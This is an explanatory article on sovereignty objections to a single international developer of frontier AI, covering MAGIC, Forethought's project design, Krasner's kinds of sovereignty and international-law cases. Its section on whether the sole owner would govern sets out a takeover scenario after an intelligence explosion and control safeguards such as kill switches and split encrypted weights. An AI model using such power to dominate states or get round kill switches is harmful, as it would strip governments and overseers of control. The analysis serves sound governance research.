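# Sovereignty objections to giving up the national right to develop frontier AI

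## What a single international AI developer would be, and what states would give up

Under an international monopoly on frontier AI, only one international body may develop the most capable AI systems, and states agree not to build such systems themselves. A few researchers have proposed this as a remedy for the dangers of advanced AI, reasoning that a sole developer has no rival to race against and can stop when a system looks unsafe. States would give up a freedom they hold today, the right to develop. Any government with the money, chips and engineers may now build a frontier system on its own territory and under its own control, or let its companies do so, though few countries have the means. The sovereignty objections to a monopoly centre on the claim that each state should keep this right.

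### Frontier AI and the means of making it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the large training runs that produce them. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to adjust a system's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine how it behaves, until it fits an enormous body of data. Compute is the processing power needed to train a system and then run it. Engineers measure the compute used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of its GPT-4 (2023) at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much.

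Most proposals for limiting AI would do so by limiting compute, because chips, unlike ideas, are physical, scarce and fairly easy to trace. Belfield found that many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

Once a training run ends, the developer can keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, or it can publish them. Anyone with the hardware can run and adapt a published model, called an open-weight model. A country can therefore make heavy use of advanced AI, and even adapt it, without conducting a frontier training run, which is what the right to develop covers.

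### Oversight body, joint project, monopoly

Proposals for international AI institutions differ most in what they leave a state free to do. An oversight body sets standards, verifies that developers meet them or brings states together, but develops no AI itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes one such body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization. The paper's precedents for it include the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear facilities, and the International Civil Aviation Organization. A state under such a body may still train any AI it can afford, as long as it follows the rules it has accepted.

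States could enforce those rules by restricting trade. Ho and colleagues suggest that states might refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries without the aviation body's certification. Belfield would allow only states with a certified regulatory regime to import advanced chips. Under either proposal, a state that meets the standard would still be allowed to build frontier AI.

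A joint project is an international AI developer that members fund and govern together while remaining free to build their own systems. The usual comparison is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, which European countries founded because the machines had become too expensive for them to build separately. Members contribute money and some of their best people, but they keep the right to do physics at home. Germany, for example, belongs to CERN and also runs its own accelerators.

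An international monopoly also bars states from training frontier systems, no matter how safely they propose to do it or whom they would let inspect the work. A state may still use what the monopolist supplies, train systems below the treaty's limit, and vote in the governing council if the treaty gives it a vote.

The phrase "CERN for AI" tends to obscure this distinction. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, cite CERN as a parallel for their sole developer because only CERN has a Large Hadron Collider. But no treaty forbids other countries from building a second collider, and they haven't built one because of the expense.

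### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues propose the clearest design for a monopoly, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced models above a set amount of compute, and a global moratorium would bar everyone else from doing so.

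States would found the developer by treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that powerful countries such as the United States and China would champion it, and that a first coalition would form around them, with an early, credible promise that all other countries can take part. They think the process could start with national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries that together oversee most advanced AI development.

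Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations for a single training run. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 took about twenty times as much, so the ban would have covered a model already on the market when they wrote. They would lower the limit over time, because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. A state that joined would therefore be giving up a growing class of work, at a pace that depends on whoever sets the limit. Narrow systems, such as those for reading medical images or detecting fraud, would remain unrestricted.

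Members would order cloud-computing companies on their territory to block training runs above the limit, and would verify one another's compliance. They would also track advanced chips, and deny those chips, their designs and the equipment for making them to countries that stay out or break the rules. A member would therefore give up some control over its data centres and semiconductor trade, as well as the right to carry out such training runs itself. Researchers who went to work at MAGIC would sign non-compete clauses, so they could not take their expertise to developers at home.

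In return, members share what the consortium produces. Hausenloy and colleagues expect scientific results first, similar to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins. Sharing such results with one more country costs almost nothing. If general-purpose systems later proved safe, members could deploy them, and the profits would need to be divided fairly. Hausenloy and colleagues call for a mechanism to do this but do not design one.

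A sceptical government would probably look hardest at access. MAGIC would keep its systems off the internet and vet its research before showing it to outside scientists, including those from member states. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that wide membership is in tension with tight security. They propose broad participation in the moratorium and narrow participation in the most advanced research, so many members would be bound by the ban without taking part in that research. They argue that these states would still have reason to join, for the economic benefits and for a safer world. They expressly leave aside political feasibility, which includes whether governments would agree.

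### Developers without a ban, and one that begins with a cap

The Frontier AI Collaborative, which Ho and colleagues also sketched in 2023, would be an international developer that leaves members and outsiders free to continue their own programmes. This partnership of governments and companies would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it to societies that the market serves badly. It might buy access from existing developers, as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk contracts for low-income countries, or build systems itself.

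Sovereignty comes up only in the terms of admission. Ho and colleagues raise the possibility of offering membership to states that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI, and of excluding states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes. They are lukewarm about their own proposal because poor countries lack infrastructure and training as well as access, and because a system powerful enough to affect international stability may be too dangerous to spread.

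Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western AI companies, which he thinks should resemble the F-35 fighter programme more than CERN. Allies would share the cost and contribute chips, talent and energy. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and Belfield thinks it is likely that the US government would make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners. If the first training runs went well, the remaining corporate and national projects would merge into the partnership.

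He rules out banning them. Instead, chip companies would give the partnership priority for their most advanced products, and might eventually sell them only to it, while everyone else got the previous generation. Developers outside the partnership could build smaller models or adapt the partnership's. China would be excluded, and existing restrictions on chip sales would continue to hold it back.

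An ally in this position would not have promised to forgo its own frontier system, but it would lack the means to build one. The legal difference from MAGIC is large, though the practical difference may look small to a defence minister. Belfield acknowledges that the plan concentrates power, reducing perhaps four projects to perhaps one. Allies could still walk out, and he thinks the threat could give them some leverage because the partnership would need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories.

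A monopoly could also arise from loosening a stricter rule. In the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) supposes that NATO members and China have already agreed to cap the compute anyone may use to train an AI, and asks what should allow them to raise the cap. One candidate, from a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues, is the creation of a global AI development project. Finke assumes that everyone outside the project would stay under the original limits, which would make the project a monopoly at the frontier.

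Finke grades seven types of condition and rates this one "low" on preserving sovereignty, the same as an agreement with no provision for relaxing the cap. Finke observes that the project could become powerful relative to any single member, so few governments would naturally want to create it. If the agreement named a particular country as a required participant, that country could keep the cap in place for everyone by not joining.

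Finke's own recommendation is a five-year agreement that does not include the project. During those five years, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap, and each state could withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The concern for sovereignty here is practical, because a state that feels too tightly bound is more likely to break the agreement.

### What governments have asked for

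Governments have so far limited themselves to oversight. On 21 September 2026, a group of leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the Finnish president's website. Its 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission, and include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Press reports, including The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026), put the number of countries at 21. The call remains open to others, but the United States and China did not sign.

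The signatories want mandatory testing of models before release, with independent evaluators. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The institution would have no role in developing AI, and the signatories' companies could keep developing it.

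*Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reported that the Call echoed a global body proposed by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Nine days earlier, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* (Chen, 2026) had reported a new plan from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic's proposals from June give the best idea of the kind of institution it has had in mind. In them, the company argued that the leading laboratories need a coordinated way to halt development if the risks rise. Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* reported that this would require agreement on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who oversees it. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that no existing body has the standing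 to call a pause.

Amodei's essay of the same month proposed a narrower membership. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) criticises the international part of the essay as a closed group of states that would coordinate regulation, share chips among trusted partners and restrict access for adversaries. Neither June proposal would have an international institution build AI.

Even a pause on AI development raises questions of sovereignty. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objects that an effective pause would mean "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide", and that the hard part is getting rival states to commit to the institution at all.

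The most recent official step came at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, which closed on 23 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said there that all countries should have the chance to build, test and use AI on terms they set themselves. She also reported support among the participants for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Both goals are compatible with an oversight body, but a single international developer would prevent countries from building frontier AI themselves.

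As of December 2026 no government has proposed an international monopoly, so none has had to respond to such a proposal. Official statements are therefore good evidence of the reasons governments give, but much weaker evidence of how they would vote on a monopoly. A government that refuses even an oversight body would often refuse a monopoly more firmly, since a monopoly takes more. But a government may reject oversight because it expects rivals to cheat while its own companies comply, and a monopoly that worked would stop the rivals too. Leaders who signed the Call might not support a monopoly either, because the institution they endorsed leaves their countries free to develop frontier AI.

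States object to giving up this right on four grounds. The legal objection is that international law leaves each state free to develop technology on its own territory unless it consents to give up that freedom. Developing countries add that they need to build AI to catch up, and that a ban would make permanent the lead of those who built first. The security objection is that a state relying on someone else for a decisive technology would no longer control its own survival. The cultural objection is that a single developer's systems would bring its choices about language and values into societies that could no longer build their own systems.

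## Which kinds of sovereignty a monopoly would remove

All four objections appeal to sovereignty, but people use the word for different things. A lawyer who says a monopoly would violate sovereignty usually means an outside body would exercise authority on national territory. An industry minister may mean the country would own no advanced AI. A treaty could produce either result without the other.

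### Krasner's four meanings, and a fifth

In *Sovereignty* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished four meanings of the word and argued that states have never been as sovereign as many people suppose.

International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which allows a government to sign treaties as their equal. The communist states of eastern Europe had it throughout the Cold War, but they lacked freedom from outside authority because the Soviet Union had imposed their regimes and penetrated their institutions. Krasner at first called this freedom Westphalian sovereignty, after the peace of 1648. *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) renamed it after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, since the peace had almost nothing to do with the idea.

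Domestic sovereignty is a government's authority at home and its ability to enforce that authority. Zaire had little of it in the 1990s, though other states still recognised Zaire. Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border, such as goods, money, people and data. A state that cannot stop drug smugglers lacks this control, even though nobody disputes its right to police the border.

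A state can have some of these kinds of sovereignty and lack others, and it can use one kind to reduce another. For example, the members of the European Union used their legal standing to sign treaties that placed a European court above their own courts.

Many documents about "AI sovereignty" focus on material self-reliance, which Krasner left out. Broadly, AI sovereignty is a state's ability to decide how AI is built, supplied and used within its borders, but writers disagree about how much the state must own to have it. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) defines it as domestic control over data, compute, talent and energy. The "strong" version requires every part to be domestic, while the "weak" version allows trusted allies to control some of them. According to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, the chipmaker Nvidia has done much to spread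 the idea that countries should own their AI, and has profited from it.

Other definitions of sovereignty require less ownership. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) calls full self-sufficiency impossible for most countries and defines sovereignty as agency and choice. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, also prefers the term "AI agency". Governments use the word differently too. According to *What Does Sovereignty Mean, Anyway?*, in the newsletter Continental Currents, the Trump administration uses "sovereign AI" to mean foreign countries running systems on their own terms, built on American chips and models. Governments such as India's typically mean domestic control over computing, data and model development.

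Under Frazier's strong definition, a monopoly would end AI sovereignty at the frontier for every state. It would also weaken sovereignty under the Blair Institute's more modest definition. A state with secure access to the monopolist's systems could still decide how to use them, but the institute also wants states to have real options among models and partners, and a monopoly would leave only one supplier at the frontier.

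### What each institution would take

International legal standing is the safest of the five. A state uses its power to make treaties when it joins an oversight body, a joint project or a monopoly, and other states still recognise it afterwards. Joining may also raise a small country's standing. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies Krasner's categories to national AI policies and places coalitions under this heading. Its examples include the AI playbook that Singapore and Rwanda produced for a forum of 108 small states.

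The exception is a state that joins under threat. Krasner considers legal sovereignty compatible with any agreement a state was not coerced into signing. He distinguishes contracts, which leave no party worse off, from coercion, in which a stronger state makes a weaker one worse off by threatening it or acting without it. A monopoly could involve both. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a detailed design from the research group Forethought, proposes that nine founding members ban all frontier training outside a common project. Other countries that stopped such training would be "in good standing", and the rest would lose all AI-related trade. The founders would be making a contract. But a country that now buys chips freely and wants to keep its own programme would be worse off whether it stopped training or refused, which looks like coercion by Krasner's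 test.

A monopoly would reduce a country's freedom from outside authority more than any other kind of sovereignty. An outside body would decide which training runs the country's own companies may carry out, and could change the rule later. Its inspectors, or those of other members, would check compliance. A joint project would take away almost none of this freedom, apart from the legal immunities that a host country grants to any international laboratory. The effect of an oversight body depends on its powers, and the loss is small if it publishes standards that national regulators apply. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) also considers a stronger kind, in which nobody could run a large training job without the body's permission. For a country that was refused, the effect would be much like a ban.

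It also matters who controls the outside body. In Forethought's design, the United States holds 52 per cent of the votes and the eight other founders share 15 per cent, an average of less than 2 per cent each. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not make them alone. Canada or Japan would therefore be accepting a formally international authority whose daily decisions were largely American. Forethought defends the weighting as necessary to get the United States to take part.

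A monopoly would increase a government's domestic control in some ways and reduce it in others. A government that joins an oversight body gains information about AI companies that it may now struggle to supervise, and a monopoly treaty would oblige it to acquire firm powers over its data centres. But it would have less control over the systems that its ministries and hospitals use, because the monopolist could alter or withdraw them. Most governments are already in this position. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls, notes that the fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from the United States and China, and that almost every other state uses frontier AI through foreign interfaces and cloud services. A monopoly would change the supplier for these states, but dependence on an outside developer would be new for the United States and China.

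A monopoly would weaken a country's control over its border in two ways. Members would have to track advanced chips and refuse to sell them to outsiders, though an oversight body might also require this. And if the models run on the monopolist's computers, every question a civil servant or company asks would send data out of the country. Governments already care about such transfers. Yew and colleagues cite the South Korean data protection authority's investigation of the Chinese company DeepSeek for sending Korean users' data abroad without the required safeguards.

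A monopoly would, by design, end material self-reliance at the frontier. An oversight body would not affect it. A joint project might increase it by giving members experience and perhaps hardware, but could also draw scarce engineers away from national programmes. Few states have much self-reliance to lose. The Blair Institute reports that the United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, and that only 32 countries have data centres built for AI. The other countries would be giving up the option to build later.

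| Kind of sovereignty | Oversight body | Joint project | International monopoly | Where the monopoly's effect comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International legal standing | Intact | Intact | Intact, unless others coerce the state into joining | Pressure to join |
| Freedom from outside authority | Small loss if states apply the rules; large if the body licenses training | Almost no loss | Large loss | The ban, then inspection |
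| Effective domestic control | Probably a gain | Little change | Gain over companies; loss over systems in public use | Inspection duties (gain); dependence (loss) |
| Control of cross-border flows | Some loss over chips | Little change | Loss over chips and data | Inspection (chips); dependence (data) |
| Material self-reliance | No loss | Possible gain | Total loss at the frontier | The ban |

### The ban, the inspectors and the single supplier

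States that could otherwise build frontier AI lose the most from the ban. No design can remove this loss, because without a ban the monopoly would be just a joint project. Negotiators can only adjust how much the ban covers and how long it lasts.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a monopoly to need less intrusive monitoring than a cap on everyone's development, though it may weaken national sovereignty. This is because inspectors enforcing common rules have to look inside each data centre and tell permitted work from forbidden work. If only one body may train large systems, any large run elsewhere is a violation, and counting chips may be nearly enough to detect it. A government that mainly fears foreign inspectors in its military data centres might therefore prefer the monopoly. The advantage shrinks if fairly modest systems can help to make biological weapons, because the world would then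 need wide verification anyway, as Emery-Xu and colleagues concede.

Dependence is the easiest of these losses to reduce. The Blair Institute advises every country to keep enough computing capacity at home for critical services such as health care and national security. A monopoly would allow this, because states could still run open-weight models and train systems below the limit. The monopolist could also let member governments run their own copies of its models, though each copy would add to the risk of theft. States would still fear losing access to the best systems. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, the reaction abroad focused more on the American "kill switch" than on the model's dangers, according to Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance.

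### Binding oneself by treaty

Supporters of a monopoly can reply that, legally, a state that promises not to build frontier AI is using its sovereignty, just as a person who signs a contract is using their freedom. The classic authority for this is the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923).

In March 1921 the English steamship Wimbledon, chartered by a French company, reached the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany turned it away, citing its neutrality in the war between Poland and Russia. The ship waited eleven days, then sailed through the Danish straits instead. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. Germany argued that the treaty could not apply here, because a neutral state's rights were an essential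 part of its sovereignty and it could not have renounced them in advance.

The Court disagreed. It accepted that a treaty of this kind restricts how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but did not consider the treaty an abandonment of sovereignty. It held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty." It cited the rules for the Suez and Panama canals, which placed permanent limits on the states that owned the land.

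The judgment supports the case for a monopoly less than the quotation suggests. Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of renewed war, so the case is a weak example of free consent. The Court also agreed that when a clause's meaning is in doubt, its effect on sovereignty is a reason to read it narrowly. The German judge, Schücking (1923), went further in his dissent, arguing that such a burden on a state's territory should limit its sovereignty as little as possible. A treaty that gave an AI monopolist a vague power to lower the limit on national training would invite the same dispute over how narrowly to read it.

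Critics can accept the judgment, which concerns whether a state may bind itself, and still object that the state might be unable to free itself later. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke discusses, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Negotiators can write an exit clause, and probably would, but the practical obstacles are harder to overcome. A country that has trained no frontier system for ten years has no team that knows how to train one, and the monopolist's systems may by then be far ahead. There is also a commitment problem, because the monopolist might no longer have any reason to keep its early promises.

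Legal permanence can differ greatly from practical permanence, as the canals show. Panama granted the United States control of the canal zone "in perpetuity" in 1903, and the United States handed the canal back at the end of 1999. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company in 1956. Both countries could recover what they had lost because the canals were still there, on their territory. A state's capacity to build frontier AI consists mostly of people, chips and recent experience, which would no longer be there when the state wanted to resume development. Even under a temporary treaty, a state could therefore lose that capacity for longer than Panama lost the canal zone.

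### Coal, steel and uranium

Western European states have twice placed a strategic industry under a common authority. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty that founded the European Coal and Steel Community. Countries needed coal and steel to wage war, and the French government wanted German heavy industry under rules that Germany could accept because France accepted them too.

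The member states gave a nine-member High Authority the power to tax coal and steel production, fine companies and forbid mergers. Its decisions bound companies directly, even if their governments objected. In a crisis it could set production quotas, but only with the consent of a council of national ministers. When it asked for quotas during the coal glut of 1959, the ministers refused.

The treaty left the ownership of mines and mills alone, along with most decisions about wages, and each member country remained free to make steel. If the High Authority found that a planned plant relied on forbidden subsidies, it could bar the company from using outside finance, but the company could still build the plant with its own money. West Germany even gained autonomy, because the Community replaced tighter controls that the Allies had placed on the Ruhr after the war. The Community was in effect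 an oversight body with unusually strong powers. The members still had their steelworks when the treaty expired in 2002, after fifty years.

Euratom, the atomic energy community that the same six states founded in 1957, went further on paper. It legally owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil programmes. Its supply agency had first claim on nuclear material produced in the member states and the sole right to sign supply contracts. Community inspectors could enter civil sites.

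In practice the members gave up less than this suggests. Whoever lawfully held the material had an unlimited right to use and consume it, so the change of ownership made little difference to power stations. Each country kept deciding whether to have nuclear power, which is why France still relies on it and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The inspections did not cover material that a member was processing for defence, and France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, two years after the treaty took effect.

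An AI monopoly would reverse the Euratom bargain, in which the community took title to fissile material and members kept the use of it. Data centres would stay with their present owners, who would be forbidden the use that matters most. The two communities are good evidence that rival states will share authority over an industry they consider vital, and will accept binding decisions and intrusive inspection. They are little evidence of whether states would close the industry at home, since neither community asked its members to do so.

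Britain's departure from Euratom in 2020 was tedious but manageable, because Britain had kept its reactors and engineers while it was a member. The British nuclear regulator took over the inspections, and the government signed new cooperation agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia. A country leaving an AI monopoly would have similar administrative work to do, but it would have no frontier AI industry of its own.

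### Whether the sole owner would be a government

Some writers think a list of separate losses misses the main one. They argue that if frontier AI becomes powerful enough, its only owner would rule the world in practice, whatever the treaty called it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) applies this reasoning to the first project to build AGI, whoever runs it. It treats the outcome as a possibility worth taking seriously but does not call it likely.

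Forethought's argument starts by assuming that developers can make AI systems follow instructions. Someone must then have final authority over those systems, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. The argument next assumes an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and quickly produces systems far beyond human ability. The project could then dominate everyone else unless they checked it at once. Forethought imagines it automating nearly the whole economy, quickly raising an army, and disarming other powers without bloodshed or stopping them from building similar systems. Others would regain power only if the project chose to give it back.

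Yew and colleagues quote the usual definition, under which a state claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. An AI monopolist would have no territory and no recognised right to use force on anyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that it might lack the means, much as a scientific agency could understand warheads without having missiles to deliver them. This is a fair reply as long as frontier AI needs somebody else's army to hurt people, but it no longer holds if the systems can disable power grids by themselves, or design and direct weapons factories faster than governments can respond.

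The claim that a monopolist would be a government depends on several premises about coercive power. Its AI systems must obey its board rather than the states that host its data centres. They must be able to turn intelligence into force without those states' help and before anyone reacts. It must also be impossible for anyone to switch them off. If any of these premises is false, the monopolist would still be very influential, but it would not govern anyone.

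Several proposed safeguards are meant to make the last premise false. Forethought would spread the project's data centres across the founding members, give each founder's leaders access to kill switches, and split the encrypted weights so that unlocking them requires two thirds of the founders. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest the cruder method of putting the machines where any major power could bomb them. Such measures work best early on. Once a country's banks and hospitals run on the monopolist's systems, its leaders would damage their own economy by using the kill switch, and they would have to recognise the danger in time to use it.

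An international monopoly satisfies some of the premises more easily than a private company would. A government can monitor and seize a company on its territory, and rival states can threaten a single country with war or cut off its supply of chip-making parts. Forethought concedes that such threats work less well against a consortium that includes the whole chip supply chain and has fewer enemies outside it. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a single member might also capture the institution, which would make that member the de facto government. Finke raises a milder form of this concern, that a common project could outgrow any one of its members.

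If the monopolist's lead is small, most of this no longer applies. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. He reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and that the quickest gigawatt-scale project now planned should take twelve. With a gap of that size, a large state that still had chips and engineers could leave the treaty and return to near the frontier in perhaps a year or two. The monopolist could charge it high prices or refuse to serve it, as any important supplier can, but could not give it orders. A small state without chips would be in a weaker position, but it could turn to another country once one had left the treaty.

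A small lead, however, creates a different problem for sovereignty. Emery-Xu and colleagues hope that a monopolist with a huge head start would need little policing, because nobody could expect to catch up. If the gap is seven months, a member that cheated could catch up, so the other members would want far more inspection and quicker punishment. Supporters of a monopoly therefore cannot ease both worries at once, because a lead large enough to make inspectors unnecessary is also large enough to raise the fear of a world government.

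Even if the monopolist's lead started small, an effective ban would widen it by holding everyone else below the limit while the monopolist kept advancing. To address this, Forethought proposes making the first treaty temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. This is sensible if progress is gradual, but in the fast scenario that Forethought worries about, the project could become too strong for the members to bargain with before they negotiate the permanent arrangements.

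## Whether international law gives states a right to develop AI

A government that claims a right to build frontier AI could mean any of four things in law. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished them in 1913 because judges were using "right" for legal relations that work differently.

A state has a liberty to do something when it has no duty not to do it. If states have a liberty to develop frontier AI, a government breaks no rule by training a model, but nobody has to help it. A claim-right puts a duty on somebody else, so a claim-right to frontier AI would oblige other countries to supply chips or models. A state has an immunity when others cannot change its legal position without its consent, for example by outvoting it. A power is the ability to change a legal position. The relevant power here is waiver, which lets a state sign away a liberty it has.

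States are free to develop frontier AI, within the limits set by the duty of care they owe one another over dangerous activities. General international law gives them no right to be supplied by others. Other governments cannot take away a state's freedom to develop frontier AI, but the UN Security Council can, unless the state is one of the five with a veto. A state can certainly waive this freedom itself, as the Wimbledon judgment confirmed. A monopoly treaty would rely on that power to waive, so the legal objection matters most for a state that refuses to sign.

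### The liberty to build

In August 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, the French officer on watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it.

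The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey in 1927. It reasoned that the rules binding on states come from their own free will, expressed in treaties or accepted custom, and concluded that "[r]estrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." On this approach, a government need not show that it has permission to train a frontier model. Anyone who objects must identify a custom, or a treaty the state has joined, that forbids the training, and no treaty currently does.

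The Lotus judgment is a weaker authority than its fame suggests. The judges split evenly, so the president's casting vote decided the case, and it concerned criminal jurisdiction, not dangerous technology. Wani (2026), writing in Japanese, re-examines whether the judgment established a general principle that international law allows whatever it does not prohibit. In 2010 Bruno Simma, then a judge of the International Court of Justice, called that way of thinking old and tired. He argued that the law may be silent on a matter without conferring an entitlement.

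States can also end such a liberty by agreement, as they did with this one. A 1958 convention allowed only the ship's own state and the accused's own state to prosecute after a collision on the high seas, so Turkey could not have tried Demons under it.

The International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities* judgment (1986) is closer to the case of frontier AI. The United States had armed and trained rebels in Nicaragua and mined the country's ports, partly on the grounds that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive. The Court called this irrelevant. It held that a state's level of armaments is limited only by rules the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise", and that this applies to every state.

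If international law leaves a state free to buy as many tanks as it likes, it can hardly be stricter by default about a technology with mostly civilian uses. This argument is strong, but the Court was rejecting an excuse for using force, and it considered how many weapons a country had, not a technology that might escape its owner's control. Supporters of a monopoly fear that frontier AI could accidentally injure people abroad, which a tank in a depot is unlikely to do.

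Other rules protect the liberty to develop AI from some kinds of interference. The UN Charter forbids the use of force, so a country may not bomb its neighbour's data centre to stop a training run, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. This gives the neighbour a claim-right, because other states have a duty not to attack. But the protection is not specific to AI, since it also covers steelworks and ministries, and it does not oblige anyone to sell the neighbour chips.

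### Why nobody has to supply chips or models

In the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice also held that a state may end trade relations whenever it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific obligation prevents it. The United States had cut Nicaragua's sugar import quota by 90 per cent in September 1983 and imposed a general trade embargo in May 1985. The court found that the embargo undermined the purpose of the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce, but that the sugar cut did not go far enough to do so. It considered economic aid largely voluntary, so ending it could violate the treaty only in exceptional circumstances.

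A country that wants a legal claim to foreign chips must therefore rely on a commitment the supplying state has made. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid export bans on goods, but let a government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. China filed a WTO complaint against American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States answered that national security was not a matter for the organisation to judge.

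The American block on foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that access is now a strategic concern, as The Korea Times' *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* argues. Every other country remained free to build its own model, but the block gave none of them a general legal claim to Anthropic's.

Some designs for an oversight body depend on this freedom to refuse trade. Ho and colleagues suggest that states refuse AI imports from uncertified countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes letting certified countries withhold chips as well. Forethought's founders would enforce their monopoly in much the same way. In the Nicaragua case the Court did not regard the American economic measures as unlawful intervention, so general international law would probably allow much of this pressure, although trade treaties would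 restrict it.

States can create a claim-right by treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to helping others use it, but no equivalent treaty exists for AI. Developing countries can cite the Declaration on the Right to Development, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1986 as a resolution rather than a treaty.

### The duty not to harm other countries

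Since a liberty is the absence of a duty, any duty of care towards other countries limits it. The classic case is the Trail Smelter arbitration, over a plant in British Columbia whose sulphur fumes damaged crops and forests in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious and clearly proven injury by fumes in another state. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held more broadly that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights.

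The same court's Pulp Mills judgment (2010) concerned two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. The Court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid causing significant damage to another state's environment, and must assess the likely effects beforehand if the risk crosses a border.

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice drew on all these precedents in its advisory opinion on climate change. Some governments had argued that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another, as with the smelter's fumes. The Court disagreed and applied it to damage that many countries cause together. The opinion is not binding, but it is the Court's fullest account of what the duty involves.

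The judges did not shut the plant in either of the industrial disputes. The Trail tribunal ordered compensation and set up a system for controlling the fumes. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform the joint river commission in time, but it did not find unlawful pollution and declined to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill. These precedents are discouraging for supporters of a monopoly because they govern how a state runs a dangerous activity without taking the activity away from it.

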